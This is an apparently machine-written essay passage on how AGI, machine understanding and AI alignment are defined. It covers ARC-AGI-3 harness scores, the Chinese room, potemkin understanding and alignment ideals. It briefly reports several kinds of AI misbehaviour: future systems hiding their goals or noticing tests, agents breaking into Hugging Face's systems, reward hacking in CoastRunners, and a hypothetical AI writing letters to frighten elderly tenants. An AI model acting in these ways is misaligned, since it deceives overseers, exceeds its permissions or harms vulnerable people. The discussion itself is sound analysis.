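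These results are also hard to use in deciding what "intelligence" names. A general factor is a pattern in scores that many things could produce, including the models' similar training text and their developers' efforts to improve on the same well-known tests. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks, because there is no variation to analyse. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so a sample containing only those two would not reveal that ability. None of the five core benchmarks measured how quickly a model learns, so Chollet could accept all of Krakauer's figures and say that they concern skill, which is not what he means by intelligence.

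### One model, two scores

An operational definition specifies the measurement or procedure for applying a term, so that anyone can run the procedure and read off the answer. The tests of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show how much the procedure has to include before such a definition could end disputes about meaning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the third version of Chollet's test as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then achieve that goal. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses the games to measure how far AI still falls short of that.

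Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it can use and remember. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

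The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings. With reasoning set to "high" in both harnesses, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, a wider gap than between the headline scores. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at the maximum setting. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

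OpenAI had already complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerned an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% in the official test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI kept the reasoning, condensed old material instead of cutting it off, and reported 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI claimed only a tripling, so the two figures can't simply be the scores before and after it changed the settings.

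There is a reasonable case for each harness. The Standard one treats every company's model alike, which suits a comparison between models. The case for the other is that a person playing the games doesn't lose their train of thought after every move, and that customers can use a model with its memory features switched on. The Decoder reports that Chollet lets testers use general settings available to all of a company's customers, but not software built for the benchmark. He accepts that companies will then use different settings, provided they report them and the cost.

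The question of Astra's "real" score is probably verbal, and the word to bar is "Astra", which can mean the trained model alone or the model with the software that OpenAI supplies. Nobody disputes either result. A report that doesn't mention the harness can still mislead people about the facts. Constantin notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still an enormous improvement.

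Even a perfect score would leave part of ARC Prize's definition untested. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, so in one sense it was at least as efficient as a human on these games. But this measure counts only the moves made during the game. Chollet's definition also counts the knowledge and practice a player starts with, and a model trained on a large part of the world's writing starts with a great deal. The games also can't test the "any skill" part of the definition. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. That prediction could turn out wrong under any definition of AGI.

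### Announcements that AGI has arrived

On the day OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era." He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing," according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It also cites ARC Prize's own warning that mastering ARC-AGI-3 does not prove that a system is AGI.

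In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, defined AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He judged that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" there, because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition, as he says, leaves out the physical world and most whole jobs. Someone who included them could accept all his observations and still conclude that the model was further from AGI.

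The same month, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* traces his statement to an Anthropic researcher's announcement that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots could not match an untrained eight-year-old.

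These two statements don't conflict. A machine could prove the hypothesis but be unable to drive, and LeCun's examples concern physical skill and speed of learning, which a mathematical proof does not test. He had made a similar point on the podcast nearly a year earlier by comparing robots with cats. Musk did not say which model he meant or what else he expected it to do, so it is hard to find a claim they disagree on that doesn't use the word "superintelligence."

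Asking for a prediction might prevent such exchanges, but more definitions would not necessarily do so. Someone who says that AGI has arrived can predict which jobs the system could do unsupervised next year, or how much practice it would need to learn a new one. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, thezvi says that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra "has the intelligence" but had become less useful in many ways. That assessment is more useful to a reader than a verdict on whether the model is AGI.

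### What turns on the label

For several years, a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI at first decided for itself whether it had reached AGI, although it had an obvious interest in the answer. The definition in OpenAI's charter was hard to apply to a contract. Tech Trenches cites a report that the companies agreed in 2023 on a very different definition, under which AGI meant systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit.

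By those definitions, the same system could be AGI under the charter but not under the contract. A cheap system that did most human work in a competitive market might earn little profit, and a company could earn $100 billion from a system that did only a few jobs well. Both sides could have understood the two definitions perfectly and still fought over which one applied, because the answer would have determined what each side owned.

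In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later they rewrote the terms again. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, though it is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI shares revenue until 2030 whether or not it reaches AGI. Exame also says that the panel no longer exists, but Aguilera Briones finds nothing in the public documents about what happened to it.

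When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term. The timing fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because the companies have not published their reasons for removing the clause, and replacing an undefined trigger with a date is sensible drafting in any case.

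The term "AGI" still appears in OpenAI's charter, where the company promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project values safety and comes close to building AGI first. The phrase "comes close to" makes this promise even harder to apply than the old contract, and nobody outside the company has the authority to decide when the condition is met.

Aguilera Briones worries about countries that buy AI systems and also import the definitions they use to regulate them. The company or foreign body that wrote a definition may later revise it to suit itself. The paper therefore argues that governments should be able to examine and challenge such definitions, and it discloses that its author would benefit professionally if governments adopted this proposal.

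Some legislators have avoided the problem by using a measurable quantity, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", and presumes that one poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. An official can apply these rules without deciding whether a model is intelligent, but a developer who finds a more efficient way to train could build an equally capable model that stays below the threshold.

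## Whether AI systems understand

Definitions of artificial general intelligence mostly concern what a system can do. People who ask whether a system *understands* often want to know more, such as how it produces its answers or whether the words mean anything to it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time.

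Suppose two programs predict how far a dropped object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measured distances, and EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right on a test, while EQUATION gets 76% because its formula ignores air resistance. One researcher says LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply because it scored higher. Another says EQUATION does because its formula expresses how distance depends on time. The researchers agree about both scores and how both programs work, so they seem to be disagreeing about what "understanding" means.

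### Four things the word is used for

Dr Benchmark uses "understanding" to mean reliable performance. A single test is weak evidence of it. A system can pass because the questions were in its training data, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a child can fail a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs just because the question was badly worded. Success on new cases would be better evidence, especially if they differ from those the system learned from. For example, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds if its table covers only whole seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres.

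Dr Decode means an internal model that matches the structure of the subject. To show that a system has one, researchers must find states inside it that correspond to parts of the subject, and then show that changing those states changes the answers in the right way. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) connects this with compression. On its account, a good model M of some data D keeps the following sum small:

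L(D|M) + λL(M)

L(M) is the length of the model, L(D|M) is the length of what we must still write down to recover the data, and λ sets how strongly we favor a short model. LOOK-UP's table gets longer with every measurement, while EQUATION stays one line long, plus some small corrections for the air.

Other people use "understand" to mean that a system's words are connected to what they stand for. An image classifier may label a picture "class 949". Chen and colleagues say that on this view, one has to look at the classifier's history to know what the label stands for, because testing the system as it is now wouldn't be enough. The history shows that the people who labelled its training pictures were labelling strawberries. They also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that talking to her would have left the program in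 exactly the same state. If we think the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met, the reason must be its history.

Finally, "understand" can mean a conscious grasp of meaning. The philosopher Stephen Turner says that when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, the mother is not commenting on the girl's vocabulary. Showing that a machine understands in this sense would require showing that it has the relevant experiences, and there is no accepted way to measure those.

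### The Chinese room

John Searle asked readers of *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against his rules and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers. The room seems to understand Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle later set out the argument roughly like this:

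1. A program works on symbols only by their form.
2. A mind has contents, meaning that its thoughts are about something.
3. Working on symbols by their form is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise, on which nearly all of the argument depends. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, make this dependence explicit by stating their thesis as a conditional: if semantics cannot be reduced to syntax, a machine cannot understand.

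According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would be running a second mind without knowing it. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) agrees with Searle that the original room doesn't understand, but for a different reason. Such a primitive rulebook contains no model of the structure of meaning in a language. On that view, a better program might understand. Searle could not have agreed, because he held that even a program simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker would not understand.

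In the robot reply, the room has cameras and wheels, so its symbols have some connection with things outside. Searle answered that the cameras would only send in more symbols, and the man inside would not know where they came from.

Searle grants that the Chinese room performs perfectly, and he still denies that it understands Chinese even if it has a richer internal model or a connection to the world. The understanding he says it lacks must therefore be a conscious grasp of meaning. He usually wrote about "intentionality", the property of being about something, but readers probably agree with him because they imagine being the man in the room and find nothing that feels like understanding Chinese. Because the argument grants perfect performance, it gives no reason to expect a machine to translate badly.

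### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a different thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting what B will say next. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

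Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult she has designed for throwing coconuts, the octopus sends back the sort of praise that B used to send, and A takes it to be about her catapult. Then a bear attacks. A has some sticks and asks how to defend herself, and the octopus, which has no idea what a bear or a stick is, cannot help. Bender and Koller's argument is that

1. the meaning of an expression lies in its link to what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language;
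2. text contains the expressions but not the links;
3. so a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

*Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) compares Searle's room with a similar thought experiment by Bender, in which a person who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, is locked in a library of Thai books. The person may learn to produce plausible replies but will never understand the language, however long they stay.

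Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make two claims. The first is a prediction that a system which has learned only from text will fail at unfamiliar tasks. This now looks doubtful for large language models, which give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the models have read a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. The second claim is that the octopus's words are not connected to anything, and good advice would not refute that. They include the catapult to show that A can supply the meaning herself.

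The main objection to the second claim comes from causal theories of reference. Some philosophers argue that a model's words refer to Napoleon and strawberries through the people who wrote its training text, much as Putnam relied on other speakers for what his word "elm" referred to. According to Chen and colleagues, critics reply that words must be connected to things through the senses or an intention to communicate, and that language models have neither.

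Another objection is that the argument no longer describes the systems people use. Many of them also learn from images, and developers adjust nearly all of them using people's ratings of their answers. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that predicting words is all a model does because developers trained it to do that. Bender and Koller don't quite commit this fallacy, since their argument is about what the training data contain, and Millière and Buckner agree that training data plausibly limit what a model can learn.

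### What researchers believe

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software. The respondents were about 5% of the people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues within a recent three-year period. Of these respondents, 51% thought that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", and 67% thought so if the model could also learn from images and other kinds of data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding.

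The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the field should use. The even split could therefore reflect different expectations of the models or different standards for understanding. The rise from 51% to 67% is a little more informative, because the two questions differ only in whether the model learns from text alone or also from pictures. Some researchers evidently thought that text alone would leave something out. The missing element may have been a connection with the world, or they may just have expected a model with pictures to perform better.

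In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the argument in *The Debate over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. Those who believed the models understand pointed to their new abilities, while those who disagreed pointed to their brittleness. Mitchell and Krakauer thought both sides had a vague and often human-centred notion of understanding, and they asked for agreed tests of it.

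Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 question since. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a survey of 303 researchers, some of them from linguistics and neuroscience. Only 29% considered then-current language systems intelligent. The survey is a poor guide to what researchers think about understanding today, because it concerned intelligence and covered models that are now well out of date. Millière and Buckner (2026) still describe opinion about the models' capacities as "starkly polarized".

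### Right definitions, wrong examples

GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named such cases after the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

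"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts with why exams work on people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions can expose the mistake. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, which sorts examples into right and wrong, and let f\* be the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that any *human* f that agrees with f\* on all of them must be f\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on a whole keystone but differs from f\* elsewhere. If models can do this, an exam that works on people may not work on models.

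The researchers first tested understanding by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then checked whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could use it.

| Task | Published "potemkin rate", average of seven models | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
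| Produce an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong answers, so that a model that gets half of those questions right by guessing has a rate of 1.

They also had models produce examples and then judge them in a separate conversation. On average, the models' judgments contradicted their own examples 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. In a third test, models wrote, answered and marked their own questions. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

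*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone for people either. The researchers did find that adding a few correct classifications to the keystone helped only modestly. But they tested no people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 28%. The critic guesses that people would do better than the models, and still calls the results some evidence that the models generalise badly. (The post makes the models look better than they were, because it halves all three rates in the table when the paper had doubled only the first.) Some of the marking is also disputable because it relied on hired experts' opinions about which psychological biases appear in 40 Reddit posts.

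Comparing models with people can change conclusions about what models understand. Earlier researchers reported that models understand simple English statements worse than people do. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) disputes this, and finds that both people and models have particular trouble with verbs such as "kiss", where it may be unclear whether the action is mutual.

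The potemkin study is about reliable performance, and it gives a good reason not to conclude that a model has grasped a concept just because it can recite the definition. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) found the same problem in arithmetic, where models explained perfectly how to compare two decimals but could not do it reliably. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, companies have since replaced them, and nobody appears to have run the potemkin tests on the newer models.

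A related gap has narrowed in newer models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about people's rights in everyday life, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. Every model scored higher on reading the situation than on working out what it allowed the person to do. The difference averaged 24%. It was between 28% and 37% for the four weakest models but only 5% for the strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 and 4.17.

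### Looking inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside a model between question and answer. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, and argue that this research has found three kinds of it. A model can connect the many ways one thing appears, connect facts about different things, and find a principle that explains the facts.

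Their main example of the first kind is a "feature", a pattern of internal activity, that Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024. The feature was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or described it without naming it, even in another language, and when the input was a photograph of the bridge. Only that bridge produced its strongest activity, which suggests that the feature did not stand for bridges or landmarks in general.

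The researchers also tested whether the model uses the feature, because a sceptic can say that this is only a correlation. Any system that predicts text well will have internal states that vary with things in the world, and it may not use some of them. The researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was. The model normally answered that it had none, but now it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange towers.

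This shows that the feature can cause the model to talk about the bridge. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its ordinary strength. A better test of that would be to turn the feature off and see whether the model got worse at questions about San Francisco. The result also comes from one feature in a model that is now several generations old.

Beckmann and Queloz cite "grokking" as evidence that a network can discover principles. For a long time the network seems only to memorise its training examples, and then it suddenly does well on examples it has not seen. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, much as LOOK-UP's would if the formula replaced its table.

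Other AI systems get good results despite having a flawed internal model of their subject. Keyon Vafa, one of the potemkin researchers, and colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), its routes were right 99% of the time, but the map the team reconstructed from them contained streets that could not exist. Someone who cares only about ordinary taxi rides might say that the model understood Manhattan, but a driver would also want to know how it handles a closed road.

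Beckmann and Queloz accept that models rely on memorised text and crude shortcuts alongside the better mechanisms, which partly reconciles their view with the potemkin results. They still disagree with Mancoridis and colleagues on a factual question. Mancoridis and colleagues infer from the models' answers that a model has conflicting representations of one idea, while Beckmann and Queloz think models often use one representation for different appearances of the same thing. Researchers could test this by looking for a slant-rhyme feature in a model that defines slant rhyme correctly but misuses it, and turning that feature off. If the definition got worse but the examples did not, the model was probably using separate mechanisms for the two.

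### Hinton and LeCun without the word

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) cites two Turing Award winners who disagree. Geoffrey Hinton believes that today's language models understand language and can have experiences in the way people do. Yann LeCun says that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat, cannot plan or reason well, and do not understand the world.

Under the elimination test, neither side can use "understand", "comprehend" or "grasp". Part of the dispute then disappears, because Hinton was talking about language and LeCun about the world, and a machine could follow any English sentence but still be very bad at practical tasks in a kitchen.

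LeCun's other complaints can be stated without the word "understand". His complaint about reasoning looks weaker now that models solve research-level problems in mathematics, but his complaint about planning is still unresolved for robots. Hinton has often argued that a system can't predict the next word really well unless it understands what came before. Restated without "understand", his claim is that good prediction requires internal states that keep track of what the text is about. LeCun could accept that for many texts and still deny that text will teach a machine to plan a route through an unfamiliar room. Hinton probably expects more from text than LeCun does, but his claim about language doesn't imply any forecast about robots.

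Hinton and LeCun do seem to contradict each other about experience. When Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, suggested in February 2022 that large neural networks might be slightly conscious, LeCun replied "Nope" and said they lacked the necessary architecture. Hinton imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm that points to the wrong place because somebody has secretly put a prism in front of the camera. When told about the prism, the chatbot says that the object is straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of the object being to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using "subjective experience" just as we do, to say how the world would have to be for its senses to be right.

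The word "experience" now needs the same test. LeCun could agree that a machine might give such a report, and Hinton could agree with LeCun about the architecture. If they still disagreed about whether the machine had an experience, presumably Dennett would call the remaining dispute verbal and Chalmers would call it bedrock. So the dispute between Hinton and LeCun is at most partly verbal, and its hardest part is about "experience" rather than "understand".

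### Facts, reference and experience

Many of the disagreements about machine understanding are empirical. Researchers can test whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded, whether its internal map of a city includes impossible streets, or whether the same internal feature underlies both its definitions of a concept and its examples of it. They would still have to decide how many failures are too many, which depends on how the model is used, since a hospital should tolerate fewer than a poet. Findings also need dates, because a result from 2024 may not hold for a model from 2026.

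Whether a model's word "strawberry" refers to strawberries is harder to test. People can agree on the training data and on which pictures the model labels correctly, yet disagree about whether the model has inherited the word's connection to strawberries from the people who wrote the text. A theory of reference would settle this, and philosophers have reasons independent of AI for and against the candidate theories. The answer matters less than one might expect. If a chatbot writes that a certain doctor has lost her licence, the sentence has that meaning in English and can ruin her, whether or not the chatbot referred to anyone.

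A fundamental dispute about consciousness may then remain, though it isn't obvious that consciousness matters for understanding. *Understanding without Consciousness* cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks that understanding requires no inner experience. Chen and colleagues note that even in people, the feeling of having understood is an unreliable guide to whether they have. Consciousness is more plausibly needed for understanding another person's grief. Two people could agree that a chatbot comforts widows very well but disagree about whether it understands them, because they disagree about whether it can feel anything. Theories of consciousness might eventually help, but so far they conflict even about the human brain.

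### Is it mostly about criteria?

In July 2026 Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote that debates about whether AI systems understand are "often driven less by empirical disagreement" than by different philosophical assumptions about what understanding requires. Some people require competent behaviour, some the right internal organisation, and others a connection with perception and action.

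This claim fits Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, who agree on every fact, and Searle, whose mind nothing the room could do would have changed. Millière and Buckner likewise say that researchers' background assumptions determine which evidence they count as relevant. But Nguyen supports the claim with examples and a classification of views, without counting disputes or recording what the parties expect models to do. Because the claim is qualified with "often", it is easy to accept but hard to test.

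Experts who share a criterion for understanding also disagree. Among people who require an internal model, those who think AI systems understand can cite a network trained only on legal move sequences from the board game Othello, in which researchers found the state of the board. Those who doubt it can cite the Manhattan map with its impossible streets. Which case is more typical of large language models is an empirical question. People who stress the models' brittleness are also making predictions, which may or may not hold for newer models.

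Even where Nguyen is right, it doesn't follow that expert disagreements reduce to differences in definition. Two people with different criteria may only be using a word differently, as the two doctors are. But if one holds that words can get their reference through other people's texts and the other denies it, they disagree about reference, and they can state that disagreement without the word "understand". Nguyen does not claim otherwise, and says that clearer concepts make disagreements more precise without ending them.

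A survey could test the claim by asking researchers the 2022 question once for each of the four senses, and asking them to predict how a named model will score on tests that nobody has run yet. If those who say that models understand and those who say that they don't made the same predictions, Nguyen would have good evidence for the claim. If the sceptics predicted lower scores, the two sides would disagree about the models as well as the criteria.

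## What AI alignment means

A system has to be aligned *with* something, whereas "understands" at least looks like a word for something a system does by itself. In the same way, a carpenter told to put up a parallel shelf has to ask whether it should be parallel to the floor or to the ceiling, since the two may not be parallel to each other in an old house.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who talks about "AI alignment" has to say what is being aligned and what it should match. They describe three common sets of answers, which they call alignment ideals.

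| Ideal | What people want to align | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | What the developer intends |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | An outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very capable future systems | Goals that don't lead those systems to take control |

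A programmer who stops a chatbot from inventing references has made it more reliable at its task. A critic who complains that a video site's recommendations polarise its viewers is talking about social judiciousness, and may count the company and the viewers as part of the system. Takeover avoidance is about future machines that might be able to hide their real goals until nobody could stop them.

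### Do the three ideals compete?

Jha and colleagues argue that progress towards one ideal can set back another. A recommender that gets a company the clicks it wants is reliable at its task, even if users become addicted to the site. Researchers who worry about misinformation want models to make fewer things up, but those who worry about AI takeover may object, because a more accurate model is also more capable and might be better at noticing when people are testing it. Developers who penalise a model for reasoning that looks bad may only teach it to hide its intentions.

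The recommender example is convincing, since developers can clearly get what they intended and still do harm. The misinformation example is a conjecture, which Jha and colleagues list among the questions to be tested. They also go too far when they compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once. They infer that the ideals are incompatible because some measures help one and hurt another. But thicker steel makes a car safer and less economical, and a car can still be both safe and economical. An AI system could likewise do its tasks well, do society no harm and never try to take over. The examples support a weaker conclusion, that researchers with limited time and money sometimes have to choose among the ideals.

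The paper makes a better point about values. "Make the model do what its developer intends" sounds like a technical problem, but anyone who frames the problem this way has assumed that the developer's intentions are the ones that matter. Someone who objects to that assumption may seem to be objecting to the engineering.

Some of the disagreement, however, is about facts. Almost nobody wants machines to take over, so Jha and colleagues infer that researchers who prefer another ideal must find a takeover implausible. That inference is too strong, because someone could think a takeover quite likely but believe that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Either way, the two sides would still disagree about the facts if each ideal had its own name.

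### How the word acquired its meanings

The word was first used for superhuman machines. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". In a footnote, they suggested that the goals should benefit all sentient beings, including animals and any sentient machines. Their definition covers both getting a machine to pursue a goal and giving it a good one. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had earlier used the term "Friendly AI". The phrase "AI alignment" dates from around 2016, according to Jha and colleagues.

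Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, preferred a narrower definition. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do, and called this "intent alignment". The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned in Christiano's sense if it was trying to get her what she wanted but didn't know her preference.

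People may resist a narrow definition if it leaves out a problem they think is urgent. If alignment is only about an AI's motives, for example, it doesn't include protecting people's values from very persuasive machines. One critic told Christiano that using his definition felt like agreeing to his priorities. Christiano accepted that nobody should use a definition to play down a research problem, but he still wanted a word for the problem of AI motives. This was a metalinguistic negotiation, an argument over what a word should mean, and it mattered because the word was becoming the name of a field.

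Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks what an AI should be aligned with, and distinguishes six possible targets:

- **Instructions:** what the person tells it to do.
- **Expressed intentions:** what the person means by those instructions.
- **Revealed preferences:** what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer.
- **Informed preferences:** what the person would want if they were rational and well informed.
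- **Interests:** what is actually good for the person.
- **Values:** what is morally right, as an individual or a society sees it.

Instructions are a poor target for alignment because a machine may follow them too literally. Developers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Aligning the agent with its developers' intentions would have prevented this. But as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out, instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want, since, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes, a person may click on a link without benefiting from it.

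Gabriel himself proposes finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of "values" is too vague to apply. It instead defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, except those that are merely means to something else. Researchers can at least ask people about such criteria, though they would still have to decide whose criteria to use.

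AI companies now use the word "alignment" very broadly. After its agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI also saw signs of "a misalignment between the model's responses and the user's needs" in a conversation where a user asked for advice and became more and more discouraged. Under Christiano's definition, whether the model in that conversation was misaligned would depend on whether it was trying to help.

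Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what some political theorists call an empty signifier, a word that people with different aims can unite behind because it has no settled meaning. They ask researchers to say which aspects of a model's behaviour they consider important, how they define those aspects and who chose the definitions.

### Aimability and goalcraft

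A writer known as Roko proposed replacing the word "alignment". *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* defines aimability as getting an AI to do what its "creator/developer/owner/user" intends, whether that is good or bad, and goalcraft as choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Roko compares studying the two as one field to combining engine design with satellite navigation, where an engineer can build a good engine without knowing where anybody wants to drive.

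Roko says that some Twitter polls found people "relatively evenly split" between the two meanings. This is weak evidence, because the post doesn't give the questions, the figures or the number of respondents, and people who answer one writer's polls are unlikely to be typical of researchers. Even a perfect poll would show only that people define the word differently, not that this difference causes their disputes.

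The distinction is still useful, since a machine can pursue a bad goal very reliably. But "aimable" is incomplete in the same way as "aligned". The creator, developer, owner and user may be four people who want different things, so anyone using the term has to say which of them does the aiming.

Gabriel questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values they like. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a total reward. This suits utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total happiness, much better than it suits a theory on which people have rights that nobody may violate to increase the total. If he is right, the choice of training method may rule out some goals before anyone has discussed them. He says only that this "seems possible", but even the possibility makes it an empirical question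 whether the technical problem can be separated from the choice of values.

### A landlord's request

Suppose a landlord wants three elderly tenants to leave so he can raise the rent. He asks an AI system to write letters that will frighten them into going. It writes them, the tenants leave, and the landlord is delighted. The system's developer forbids this kind of use.

| What "aligned" requires of the system | Is it aligned? |
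|---|---|
| It does what its operator instructs or intends | Yes |
| It is trying to do what its operator wants (Christiano) | Yes |
| It does what its operator would want if informed and rational | Yes, unless better information would change the landlord's mind |
| It serves its operator's interests | Perhaps; that depends on whether bullying people is bad for him |
| It does what is morally right | No |
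| It reliably pursues beneficial goals (Soares and Fallenstein) | No, and the definition was only for smarter-than-human systems |
| It does what its developer intends | No |
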